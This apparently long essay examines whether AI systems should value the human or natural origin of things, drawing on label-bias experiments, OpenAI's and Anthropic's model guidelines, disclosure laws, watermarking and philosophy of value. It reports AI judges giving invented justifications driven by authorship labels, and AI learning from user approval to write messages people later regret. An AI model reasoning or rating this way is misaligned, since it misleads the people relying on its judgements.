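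Nobody has measured whether these people's lives went better or worse overall. AFP did not report whether Tomokiyo would rather have kept his list unsolved, and his mixed feelings don't tell us. These cases are also no guide to medicine, because nobody in urgent need had to wait while people practised chess or worked on ciphers.

All four cases also made the news, which makes them a poor sample. Observatories used to employ people called computers to do long calculations by hand. Machines took over that work too, and hardly anyone still does it for pleasure, apart from a few enthusiasts who compete in mental arithmetic. An AI that had studied only chess would have expected far more people to keep doing it.

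## How current AI systems and their rules treat human origin

Chess players and mathematicians could decide for themselves how much a machine's success mattered, but AI systems now make some judgements of this kind too. They grade essays, rank stories and help people write personal letters, so it matters whether they count human origin in a work's favour. Their behaviour and the rules their developers publish provide some evidence of whether they do.

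### Thirty versions of a story about a bus

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare passages by a human writer with passages by GPT-4. The human passages came from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same dull story about a bus passenger ninety-nine times, each in a different style, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney slang. Haverals and Martin took thirty of these versions and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. The people and models then chose which passage in each pair better matched the named style.

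Some people saw no author labels, some saw true labels, and the rest saw swapped labels, which attributed GPT-4's passage to Queneau. The models judged pairs under all three conditions. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

| | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| AI models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |

The label effect is the difference between the last two columns, which use the same passages with the labels swapped. For people it is 61.5 minus 47.8, or 13.7 percentage points. For the models it is 64.1 minus 29.8, or 34.3 points, which is two and a half times as large. Both figures combine two changes, because the swap gives GPT-4's passage a human label and takes one away from Queneau's. Compared with no labels, the true labels lowered GPT-4's score by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among the models.

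All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. The effect was smallest in Llama 4 Maverick and by far the largest in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model at the time.

The human label also named Queneau, so part of the effect might be respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin tested this by giving the models two other pairs of labels, "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human" and "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The effect stayed about the same size. They didn't repeat this check with people, so fame may explain some of the 13.7 points.

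A second study tested whether the result depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote all thirty exercises, for a total of 420 stories, and each model judged the stories of all fourteen, including its own. They chose the AI's version 54.5 per cent of the time without labels, 39.9 per cent with true labels and 65.7 per cent with reversed labels. The difference between the last two figures, 25.8 points, is the label effect. It ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across pairings of judge and writer. A few judges slightly favoured the AI label on one writer's work, but every judge favoured the human label overall.

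### A value, a bias or a cue

Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity from their training data and now exaggerate it. The models may instead have learned to value human origin, as Elliot valued his Vermeer, or they may just be treating the label as a hint about which answer is right.

The least likely explanation is that the models value human work. They were asked which passage fitted the style better, and someone who values human work can still admit that a machine wrote the better Cockney. The clearest example is the lipogram, an exercise that bans the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine "e"s. The models chose it in 28.9 per cent of runs when it had its true label, but in 63.9 per cent when it was labelled as human, and GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter". A mother might treasure a lipogram with nine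 mistakes because her son wrote it, but that is no reason for her to say it has none.

People did the opposite with the lipogram. The share who chose GPT-4's version fell from 38.7 to 18.2 per cent when they thought a human had written it, although only about thirty people judged it under each set of labels.

The idea that the models exaggerate a human bias fits the averages, since both groups moved in the same direction, but it fits the individual exercises less well. If the models were amplifying what people feel, we would expect them to shift most in the exercises where people shifted most. But in the Cockney exercise the models shifted by 66.7 points and people by 11.6, while in the "Feminine" exercise the models shifted by 7.7 points and people by 20.8. These figures come from small numbers of judgements, so they are only weak evidence against the idea.

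The reasons the models gave make the third explanation more plausible. Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's Cockney as "standard English with occasional slang" when told the true author, but called the same text "more natural and less forced" when the label said a human had written it. The model seems to have produced reasons for a choice that the label had already determined. People may do this too, but they weren't asked for their reasons. In separate experiments from 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same things, such as products and scientific papers. The models tended to prefer the AI descriptions when neither was labelled. So models may favour human work mainly when it is labelled as human.

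In a better test, researchers would tell a model that two passages are identical word for word and that a person wrote only one of them. They would then ask which passage is better written and, separately, which manuscript an archive should keep. A model that had learned something like provenance value would rate the passages as equally well written and choose the person's manuscript for the archive.

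Haverals and Martin ran their experiments between April and June 2025, and newer models may behave differently. If an AI grader marks down essays whose writers admit to using AI, it rewards students who use AI without saying so. An AI would also badly overestimate how much readers mind a machine's involvement if it judged by its own reaction.

### What OpenAI's rules protect

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

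When the grandmother sews the quilt, she wants something close to acting for herself. But strengthening someone's *ability* to act is different from leaving the action to them. A model could teach her to sew well and then, at her request, order a machine-made quilt. She would have more agency, but her grandson wouldn't have a quilt that she made.

Most of the Spec's rules are also defaults. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change them, with firm limits only where people need protection. A company that builds a writing app on OpenAI's model could presumably tell the model to write everything and never suggest that the user try first.

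*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's clearest example of protecting choice, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". A model that acted on its own private conclusion about what somebody really wants would be substituting its judgement for theirs.

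Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The email is a fairly easy case, because the likely regret is about the consequences. A letter of condolence to a widow would be harder, because she might prefer the user's own clumsy letter even though the model's might well be kinder and better written. Under the passage about the email, the model could raise this with the user, but it should write the letter if the user still wants it.

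In March 2026, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants its models "to pursue autonomously". Its models are supposed to follow instructions within limits, so OpenAI isn't trying to build a welfare-optimising AI in this report's sense. If this works, the models won't decide on their own to replace every quilt. But people can also give up human origins one instruction at a time, and a model that follows instructions will mostly help them.

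### What Anthropic's rules protect

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which relies more on judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. This aim is closer to that of a welfare-optimising AI, although the document also ranks human oversight of AI above Claude's other values.

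In the passage that best protects doing things oneself, Askell and colleagues accept the forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". This is a test of idealised preference, meaning what a person would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Somebody who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

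This would help a student who says she wants to learn to program. It is less clear that it would help a mathematician who wants to find a particular proof herself, since she already has the ability and isn't trying to improve. She may also have no general objection to relying on Claude. The test of reflection would cover her, because she would not endorse being shown the proof, but Claude would have to know or guess that she wanted to find it herself.

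Askell and colleagues also want Claude to foster "independent thinking over reliance on Claude" and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. This goes beyond respect for choice, because it treats how people reach a belief as important, as well as what they believe. But the reasons given are mostly instrumental. Claude talks to so many people that if it nudged them all towards its own views, they might come to think alike or depend on it too much. Askell and colleagues don't claim that a true belief is worth more because somebody worked it out alone.

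Other passages protect only users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. A climber could rely on this rule if Claude tried to talk her out of climbing a mountain, but the rule would equally protect someone who wanted to take a helicopter to the summit.

The rules on honesty give the grandson more protection. Claude should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it is dealing with, and even white lies are ruled out. So it could not tell him that his grandmother had sewn a quilt that a machine made. However, Askell and colleagues say that these rules cover Claude's own sincere assertions, not what it helps other people to say. Whether it should help his uncle write the forged note, or write a wedding speech for the friend to pass off as his own, depends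 on its judgement about harm. In practice Claude will probably write the speech, and the couple, who might have been disappointed to learn this, will never find out.

In the document, Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude and its successors might "solve problems that have stumped humanity for generations", as active participants rather than tools. Such solutions are the kind of result that troubled Buzzard's colleagues. The hope is plainly right for diseases, but Askell and colleagues don't single out problems whose main value to people lies in working on them.

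Natural origin gets much less attention than human agency. None of the five values in OpenAI's Spec is about nature. Askell and colleagues list the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the values Claude may have to weigh against one another, but they don't list wild places. Animal welfare is a poor substitute for natural origin because animals can do well in places people have made. Colossal's pups could live comfortably in an enclosure, and a rebuilt valley could be full of healthy deer.

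Claude should also give weight to how bad "unrecoverable situations" are compared with bad ones that people can recover from. This rule may not protect untouched dunes from mining. An AI that accepted the restoration thesis would classify a mine there as a temporary loss, so the rule would give it little reason to object.

Constantin reports that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

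### People who hand over a message and regret it

People sometimes hand over things to these models that they later wish they had kept. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to study about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

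Only about 1 in 2,100 conversations had the potential to seriously distort someone's value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 had the potential to seriously distort their actions. Even these rates add up to many people when millions use such systems every day, and milder cases were much more common. Some people asked Claude to write complete messages to a romantic partner or relative, then sent them with little or no change. Some came back and said things like "I should have listened to my intuition" and "you made me do stupid things".

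These remarks are weaker evidence than they seem that people value human origin. Someone whose partner is furious about a message has reason to regret sending it, whoever wrote it. If the message had worked, the same person might have come back for another. Testing whether people mind that the words weren't theirs would require asking those whose messages went well, and they have less reason to return and talk about it.

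People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their judgements or actions, but less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted on the conversation. An AI that learned from people's approval when it handed over a draft would therefore learn to write more of their messages, and would seldom learn when people regretted sending them.

### Study modes

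AI companies have withheld answers more deliberately from students than from any other group. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google have introduced similar features. Students using these features get questions about what they already know, hints, and checks of their understanding instead of a solution.

There is good evidence that this can matter. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI. Other students used a tutor version with teachers' instructions to give hints, not answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice than the students without AI, and about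 as well in the exam.

The hints avoided most of the harm, but they didn't make students better at math, at least on that exam. The researchers also tested only one tutor, built on GPT-4, and a current study mode might do better.

A study mode has students do the work themselves mostly because the work builds their skill. If an AI could edit that skill directly into a student's brain, as in Bostrom's solved world, hints would still be useful to students who wanted to solve the problem themselves, but not to those who only wanted the skill. Today's study modes serve both kinds of student without distinguishing between them, because people still have to do the work to get the skill.

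These modes are also optional. A student who switches one on in the afternoon can switch it off when she is tired that night and ask for the answer, and many presumably do. One could say that allowing this respects her choice, or that it abandons her earlier decision to use the mode. The constitution's test of what she would endorse on reflection favours the earlier decision, whereas her right to make her own choices seems to favour the later one.

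### Laws that disclose an AI origin

Lawmakers have mostly left people free to use AI and focused on requiring disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-detectable form. A deal EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply.

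Those who use the generators must disclose deepfakes, which under the Act include realistic fakes of existing places and objects as well as people. If the work is evidently artistic or fictional, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

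The exemption suggests that the law is aimed more at deception and accountability than at origin itself. A newspaper editor who checks an AI's article doesn't have to mention the AI, even if no person wrote a sentence of it. A short story about a struggling professor, like the one Abel and Johnson gave their readers, would need no visible label because it isn't a deepfake or news, although the text should carry a hidden mark. The Act therefore doesn't guarantee readers the information that changed participants' ratings in the label experiments.

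Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators delayed until 2 August 2026, requires large providers of AI image, video and audio generators to include a hidden disclosure in what they generate and offer a free tool to detect it. The act doesn't cover text.

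### How the marks work

Companies often attach signed data to pictures to record which program made or edited them. This data can give a fairly detailed history, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture.

Google DeepMind's SynthID can watermark text written by a language model. The model writes by repeatedly choosing among several plausible next words. SynthID uses a secret key to score each candidate and slightly favours those with high scores. Nobody would notice this in a sentence, but a detector with the key can find more high-scoring words in a long passage than chance would produce. In a test on about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, people rated the marked and unmarked text about equally. The mark is weak in short or factual passages, where the model has fewer word choices, and thorough rewriting or translation can remove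 it.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that an AI produced the words. It couldn't distinguish a poet who spent a month directing the AI from someone who typed "write me a poem", though Irvin's test of authorship might treat them differently. A missing watermark shows even less, because the text could come from a person or from a model that someone runs at home without one.

Marks of authentic origin could fill part of this gap. From 2028, another California law will require makers of new cameras and similar devices to offer an option to record in each file where it came from. This could help show that a photograph of a valley is real, but it wouldn't establish whether the valley itself is wild.

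## Whether these preferences are mistakes

A complete and honest record of where something came from is useful only if people have a good reason to care. Psychologists attribute much of the preference for original and natural things to habits of mind that look unreliable, such as a vague belief that an artist leaves something of himself in a painting. If such habits fully explain the preference, a welfare-optimising AI could treat it much like a superstition.

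### The debunking argument

A debunking argument uses the cause of a belief to show that the believer has no justification for it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but only by luck, so you should stop relying on it. (One species of baobab does in fact grow wild in Australia.)

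A debunking argument against provenance value would go like this:

1. People prefer originals and natural things because of some psychological process. They believe that makers leave an essence behind, or they read effort as a sign of quality, or they are attached to whatever they already have.
2. That process would give them the preference whether or not origins had any value.
3. So the preference gives nobody, including an AI, a reason to think that origins have value.

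A reply to Paul Bloom in Boston Review gives examples of belief in essences. A polystyrene cup becomes irreplaceable if it was the last one Elvis Presley drank from. Most people would probably find it more offensive to hold a cookbook that Hitler had used than a biography describing his crimes. According to the reply, Paul Rozin thinks such reactions are left over from a biological defence against infection. If so, they seem unlikely to be a good guide to the value of art.

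### Do these causes explain the preference?

The evidence about essences is weaker than it looks. *The Vanity of Small Differences* reports how Shen-yi Liao, Aaron Meskin and Jade Fletcher questioned 286 visitors to an exhibition of six tapestries by the artist Grayson Perry. Perry had designed them on a computer, and automated looms in Belgium had woven each one in about five hours. Visitors rated the tapestries' artistic quality out of seven. They also rated their agreement with statements such as that each tapestry "contains the true essence of Grayson Perry". Each extra point of agreement went with about a quarter of a point more for artistic quality, and the result was almost the same for 199 people who saw the tapestries online. (Thinking the tapestries unique went with higher ratings online but not in the museum.)

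This is only a correlation, and someone who loves a tapestry may agree more readily with anything flattering about it. Liao and his colleagues tried to change what people believed by telling half of them about the looms before asking the other questions, but it made little difference. Online participants who had just read about the looms agreed with the statements about Perry's essence as much as those who hadn't. So they probably didn't mean that Perry had left something in the wool by touching it. They may have meant that the tapestries express his ideas, which is true.

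The explanation that people treat effort as a sign of hidden quality is better supported, at least for some objects. But it doesn't explain why people would prefer one of two perfect duplicates, since the two don't differ in quality. An AI that pointed this out would be correcting an inference about quality rather than a value.

Attachment to the status quo is real, but it doesn't explain every preference for natural origins. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep theirs, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. It is unlikely that most people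 in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best. But attachment to the status quo can't explain why Elliot thought less of the mountain ash he had long admired when he learned that it was a plantation. It also doesn't explain why Rozin's travellers rated restored water as less natural, since they had no history with either kind.

The argument's other premise, that these processes would produce the preference whether or not origins had value, is less secure than it seems. The pill has no connection with baobabs, but a collector's feeling about Elvis's cup is connected with Elvis. It arises when the collector believes Elvis drank from the cup, and it usually goes away if the auction house admits he didn't. *The Vanity of Small Differences* notes that Carolyn Korsmeyer thinks it can be reasonable to care about genuine things even if the concern began in magical thinking. An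 instinct can have an unflattering origin and still respond to a real historical relation, just as people who have never heard of bacteria respond to something real when rotten meat disgusts them.

This reply shows that the instinct can detect origins, but not that origins matter. If they do matter, though, the instinct is detecting something of value, so a debunker who claims that it fails to track value must first assume that origins have none. The study of Perry's tapestries doesn't settle whether origins matter, as Liao and his colleagues say.

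The reply doesn't justify every part of the preference. Collectors don't want their celebrity keepsakes washed, even though washing a cup doesn't change who drank from it. A collector might want to keep the lip marks as evidence, but one who thinks that washing the cup would remove some of Elvis is mistaken.

Even if a debunking argument is sound, an AI would still have to consider the preference itself. On Parfit's Success Theory, fulfilling the grandson's wish for a quilt that his grandmother made can count towards his welfare, even though the wish is no evidence that such quilts are better. The argument therefore weakens the claim that the world is better with originals in it more than it weakens the claim that people are better off when they get them.

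### Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord designed a way to detect bias towards the status quo without knowing anyone's psychology. Their example is human intelligence. Many people think raising it would have bad consequences overall, and nearly all of them think lowering it would too. Anyone who holds both views must believe that people now have almost exactly the best amount. Since only a few points on a scale can be better than the points on either side, Bostrom and Ord think that people who reject a change in both directions ought to explain why, and that we should suspect bias if they can't.

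There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. A change might cost too much, which may be why Americans are right not to adopt metric units, or its risks might outweigh its possible benefits. Bostrom and Ord also speculate that the popular preference for "the natural" comes partly from status quo bias, though they don't test this.

The test can be applied to a national park where rangers cull some of the deer and burn some of the undergrowth. An AI offers to manage the park much more closely, and a regular visitor thinks this would make it worse. We then ask her whether the park would be better if the rangers did less. If she says yes, she passes, because she doesn't think the present amount of control is ideal. Bostrom and Ord say much the same of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and also seems to think parents already influence their children too much.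 Katz would presumably pass too.

If she says no, she needs to explain why. She might answer that without culling, the deer would eat all the saplings, and that with more management the park would stop being wild. That is a good reason to think the ideal amount of management lies somewhere between none and total control. But it would be quite a coincidence if the ideal were whatever the rangers were doing when she first visited. The test therefore casts doubt on where she draws the line, but not on her love of wildness.

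As an example of a preference for human origins, suppose the grandmother uses an electric sewing machine but refuses a device that would guide the cloth for her, because the quilt would be less her own work. The test asks whether it would be better still if she gave up the sewing machine. If she says no, she can explain that sewing by hand would take three winters, but she also needs to explain why it matters who guides the cloth but not what drives the needle. If she can say only that she grew up with electric machines, the test has found some bias in where she draws the line, as it did with the park.

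Bostrom and Ord also propose a stricter version, the double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that people take a permanent enhancement to cancel the effect. Years later the poison starts to disappear. It would be absurd to add more poison to stop people from becoming cleverer, so the enhancement would have been a good idea even without the poison.

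The grandmother's preference is easier to defend on this version. Suppose arthritis makes her stitching uneven, and she accepts the device to keep it neat. Then a new drug cures her hands. If she would still keep the device, she has good reason to accept it today. But she might well put it away, as people put away crutches when a leg has healed. Wanting to do her own stitching again isn't absurd in the way that poisoning the water is.

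The stricter version of the test gives the wrong result for the park. Suppose a blight threatens the trees, and the AI saves the forest by replacing them with a resistant variety it has designed. When the blight dies out, hardly anyone would want to dig up the new trees. The test implies that replacing the original trees would therefore have been a good idea even without the blight. That doesn't follow if the forest's history matters, because digging up the new trees would not bring the old history back. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord mainly set aside the possibility in dispute here, that how a state of affairs came about affects its value.

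Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought. Perfect duplicates are an obvious problem for it, because the grandson's quilt is either the original or the copy, and there is no change in the opposite direction to ask about. But we can still swap the starting points by imagining that he has slept under the duplicate for five years and then learns that his grandmother's quilt is in the attic. If he wants to fetch it, his preference isn't just attachment to what he already has.

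### Cohen's defence of what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argued that people are often right to be biased in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. In his view, anyone who happily destroys a fine statue to make room for a slightly better one treats it as a mere container for beauty. Someone who admires the statue cares about that particular statue, and not only about the amount of beauty in the square.

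In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which Cohen's essay later appeared, Bader (2013) finds that Cohen has two further grounds for the bias. A thing can matter because of its relationship to a particular person, as the quilt does. People should also accept some things as given, without always trying to shape them, which sounds much like Elliot's view of wild forests. Cohen admitted that his conservatism was "an expensive taste", but he didn't think it was absolute, since a much better statue could justify the loss.

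Bader doubts that this works if existing things just get a bonus. Suppose a statue is worth 10 and gets 3 more for already existing. The town should then replace it with a statue worth 14 but not with one worth 12. If the town wrongly puts up the one worth 12, that statue gets the bonus too and is now worth 15, more than the one worth 14, so the town has made a mistake but has nothing to correct. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people should respect.

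In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that if Cohen is right, this bias can be fully rational, because keeping the status quo often preserves something valuable. His example is Job, whose children Satan kills with God's permission. God later gives Job ten more, but even if the new family is just as good, Job has reason to wish that he had kept the old one. The visitor to the park could likewise explain that she rejects both more control and less because either would damage the park she knows. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve something may be weak and other reasons can outweigh it. He also acknowledges that he gives no new argument for Cohen's principle, so his defense won't persuade anyone who rejects it.

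Cohen's principle protects both too much and too little to account for provenance value. It protects whatever valuable things exist, however they came about. If the AI took over the park and ran it well for thirty years, the principle would start to protect the AI's park. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises a similar problem using the example of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Suppose we had a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes and could recover the original only by destroying the fake. Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep the fake and none to recover the original, but Nebel thinks we should be loyal to the original.

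Nebel argues instead that we should preserve things worth caring about for their own sake when being preserved is good *for them*. He says that bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for that ecosystem even if nobody has ever seen it. His view fits an unvisited valley better than the one in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024), which bases the bias on the pain of losing things people are attached to. It fits the quilt less well, since it is odd to think that a quilt has interests.

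Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that many of Cohen's cases depend on features such as historical significance, which can give a thing final value. If so, provenance explains much of the value Cohen wanted to protect, and an AI that respected a thing's history would often not need a separate bias towards what exists.

### What people would want if they knew more

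An AI could avoid judging these arguments itself by working out people's idealised preferences. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act only where those wishes largely agreed. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not get him what he wants.

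Some provenance preferences are like Fred's request. A shopper who buys natural vitamins only because she thinks they are safer would lose interest if she learned that they weren't. But information can also create these preferences. Elliot began to care about the origin of the mountain ash only when he knew what it was, and nobody can prefer a real Vermeer to a forgery without learning which is which. Rozin's question about chemically identical products comes closest to a direct test. Most people who preferred the natural version still did after learning that the products were chemically identical, but that was only one of the facts that might have changed their minds.

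Nebel doubts that full information would remove even status quo bias, because researchers have found it where people didn't seem to be missing any relevant facts. A philosopher could define the ideal chooser as someone who doesn't know which option is the status quo, but Nebel objects that this would assume the bias is irrational instead of showing it. An AI could make the same mistake with art by predicting what people would choose if they didn't know who had painted each picture, then concluding that well-informed people don't care about painters.

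Even if an AI avoids this mistake and still predicts that the grandson, fully informed, would be happy with the duplicate, that prediction is a poor reason to give it to him now. The prediction might be wrong, and nobody could check it against a fully informed grandson. Yudkowsky himself worried about cases where an extrapolated wish would be hard to explain to the present person. If the AI can explain the wish, it can tell the grandson what it knows and let him decide, but he has little reason to trust a prediction that it can't explain to him.

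The prediction could also be right without settling what is good for him now. A four-year-old will probably not want her teddy bear when she is fourteen, but that is no reason to take it away now. In a related point about careers, Nebel says that being a great basketball player might require him to lose his love of philosophy, and he doesn't see why he should judge his life from the point of view of someone with such different attitudes.

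Wrongly preserving something natural is also much easier to correct than wrongly destroying it. People can still develop a wild valley if they stop caring about it, but the AI can't restore the valley's history if it clears the land and people still care. This is a strong reason to wait when waiting does little harm, but a much weaker one when a patient needs a synthetic drug and a relative is holding out for something herbal.

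### Should an AI leave debunked values out?

Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, such as the argument that people favour their own species only because evolution made them tribal. Much of their reasoning also applies to the value people place on essences and originals. They point out that a successful debunking argument lowers our confidence in a value without proving the value wrong. What an AI should then do depends on how it ought to act under moral uncertainty. If it should follow the single moral theory it finds most credible, the argument might not change what it does. If it should weigh each theory by its probability and by what is at stake, a value it thinks is probably mistaken could still influence what it does, though nobody has a good way of comparing the stakes across theories.

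They conclude that AIs should err towards changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, provided that people can correct them later. Handling such arguments badly could make a safe AI dangerous, although handling them well isn't enough to make an AI safe. An AI trained to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins might go on to reject the belief that friends and family matter. It might also start to question its own values, knowing that people shaped them, often by methods that don't track the truth.

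This seems right for an AI with a great deal of power, but the AI wouldn't have to humour every debunked belief. It could tell the collector that soap won't remove any part of Elvis from the cup, and he could still refuse to wash it.

### Which preferences remain

Some of these preferences rest on a false belief. They include the collector's worry about soap, the shopper's faith that natural vitamins are safer, and a reader's special fondness for a poem she wrongly thinks a person wrote. The reader is mistaken only about who wrote this poem. She may still want poems by people, and an AI that corrected her about the author would have no grounds for calling that preference a mistake.

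Many more of these preferences serve another end. People buy hand-sewn quilts because they last, mined diamonds because they hold their value better, and human novels because they want novelists to be able to pay the rent. A mathematician may want a human proof because she expects to understand it. An AI can often serve these ends in another way, and those people should be glad if it does. The art market prices that Adler describes mostly reflect preferences of this kind too. Still, one person can have several reasons at once. Someone who buys human novels might be pleased to see novelists get a state pension and still not want to read novels written by a machine.

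The remaining preferences don't depend on a false belief or a further purpose. They include the grandson's wish for the quilt his grandmother made, another mathematician's wish to find a proof herself, and a hiker's wish for a certain valley to remain unplanned. The debunking argument doesn't refute them unless we already assume that origins have no value, and the reversal test mostly raises doubts about where people draw their lines. This doesn't prove that everyone ought to share these preferences, and someone who would be just as happy with the duplicate isn't making a factual mistake either.

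This hardly matters for the grandson and the mathematician, because their wishes concern their own lives and an AI can respect those wishes for their sake. The valley is a harder case, because if the hiker never goes there and never hears what happens to it, the AI can't protect it for her benefit. Nor can the AI learn from the psychology of hikers whether the valley is worth protecting anyway.

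## How a machine's objective could represent an outcome's history

If an AI's designers decide that a wild valley is worth protecting for its history, they still have to include that history in the AI's objective, the rule that scores how well the AI has done. The simplest kind of objective cannot represent it.

### Two routes to the same forest

Suppose a forest could have either of two histories over three moments. In one, an AI leaves it alone. In the other, the AI has cleared the forest by the second moment and, by the third, replaced it with a perfect duplicate of the forest that would have stood there anyway. If W means standing forest and C means cleared ground, the first history is W, W, W and the second is W, C, W.

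Now suppose the objective is a function U of the final state alone. Both routes end in W, so both score U(W), whatever numbers the designers choose. If clearing the forest brings in any profit, the AI should clear it under this objective. Such an objective incorporates the restoration thesis that Elliot rejected, even if its designers are unaware of the thesis.

Adding up scores over time helps a little. If standing forest is worth 10 a year and rebuilding takes two years, clearing it lowers the total by 20. But this captures only the temporary loss that Amitani discussed, which a fast enough AI would almost eliminate.

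One could object that the final states would never be identical, because loggers would remember the clearing and the timber would be in somebody's house. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that for an AI acting in the wider world, the "state" might have to be the state of the whole universe. An objective could then distinguish the two routes, but only by the traces the clearing left, and a capable AI could remove many of those.

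The direct solution is a utility function over histories, which scores the whole sequence of events instead of only the last one. The designers could set U(W, W, W) = 10 and U(W, C, W) = 6, although both end in W. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences.

Defining utility over histories constrains a machine's behaviour very little by itself. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates the resulting history above all others. The designers still have to specify which features of a history matter. They can't do this by scoring every history individually, because even ten possible states and twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences.

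### What ordinary rewards can express

Engineers usually avoid such lists by using Markov rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn more total reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the state it leads to.

Markov rewards can express some preferences about history. The designers could subtract 4 from the AI's reward whenever it clears a standing forest, and the second route would then score lower even though it leads to the same outcome. This penalty works because clearing is bad whatever else happens. A suitable reward is harder to find when the value of one step depends on an earlier step that has left no trace.

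Suppose the grandmother's family would be happy with a quilt she sewed entirely, or with one a machine made entirely, since that would at least spare her hands, but they see no point in a mixture. The machine's patchwork top is a perfect duplicate of hers, so a Markov reward must give a hand-sewn backing the same score whoever made the top, and likewise for a machine-made backing. Any choice of these two scores conflicts with the family's preferences. If the hand-sewn backing scores higher, the reward favors it even for a quilt with a machine-made top. If the machine-made backing scores higher, the reward favors it even for a quilt with a hand-sewn top. If the scores are equal, the reward treats a mixed quilt as no worse than an unmixed one with the same top.

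Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice may think of her task as a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each of the three, they found a task and an environment in which no Markov reward conveys the task. One of their counterexamples has the same structure as the quilt. Another is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, when the state contains only the agent's position.

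They also wrote an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does. When they ran it on random tasks in very small environments, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried. So the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, though random tasks may not be much like the ones people care about.

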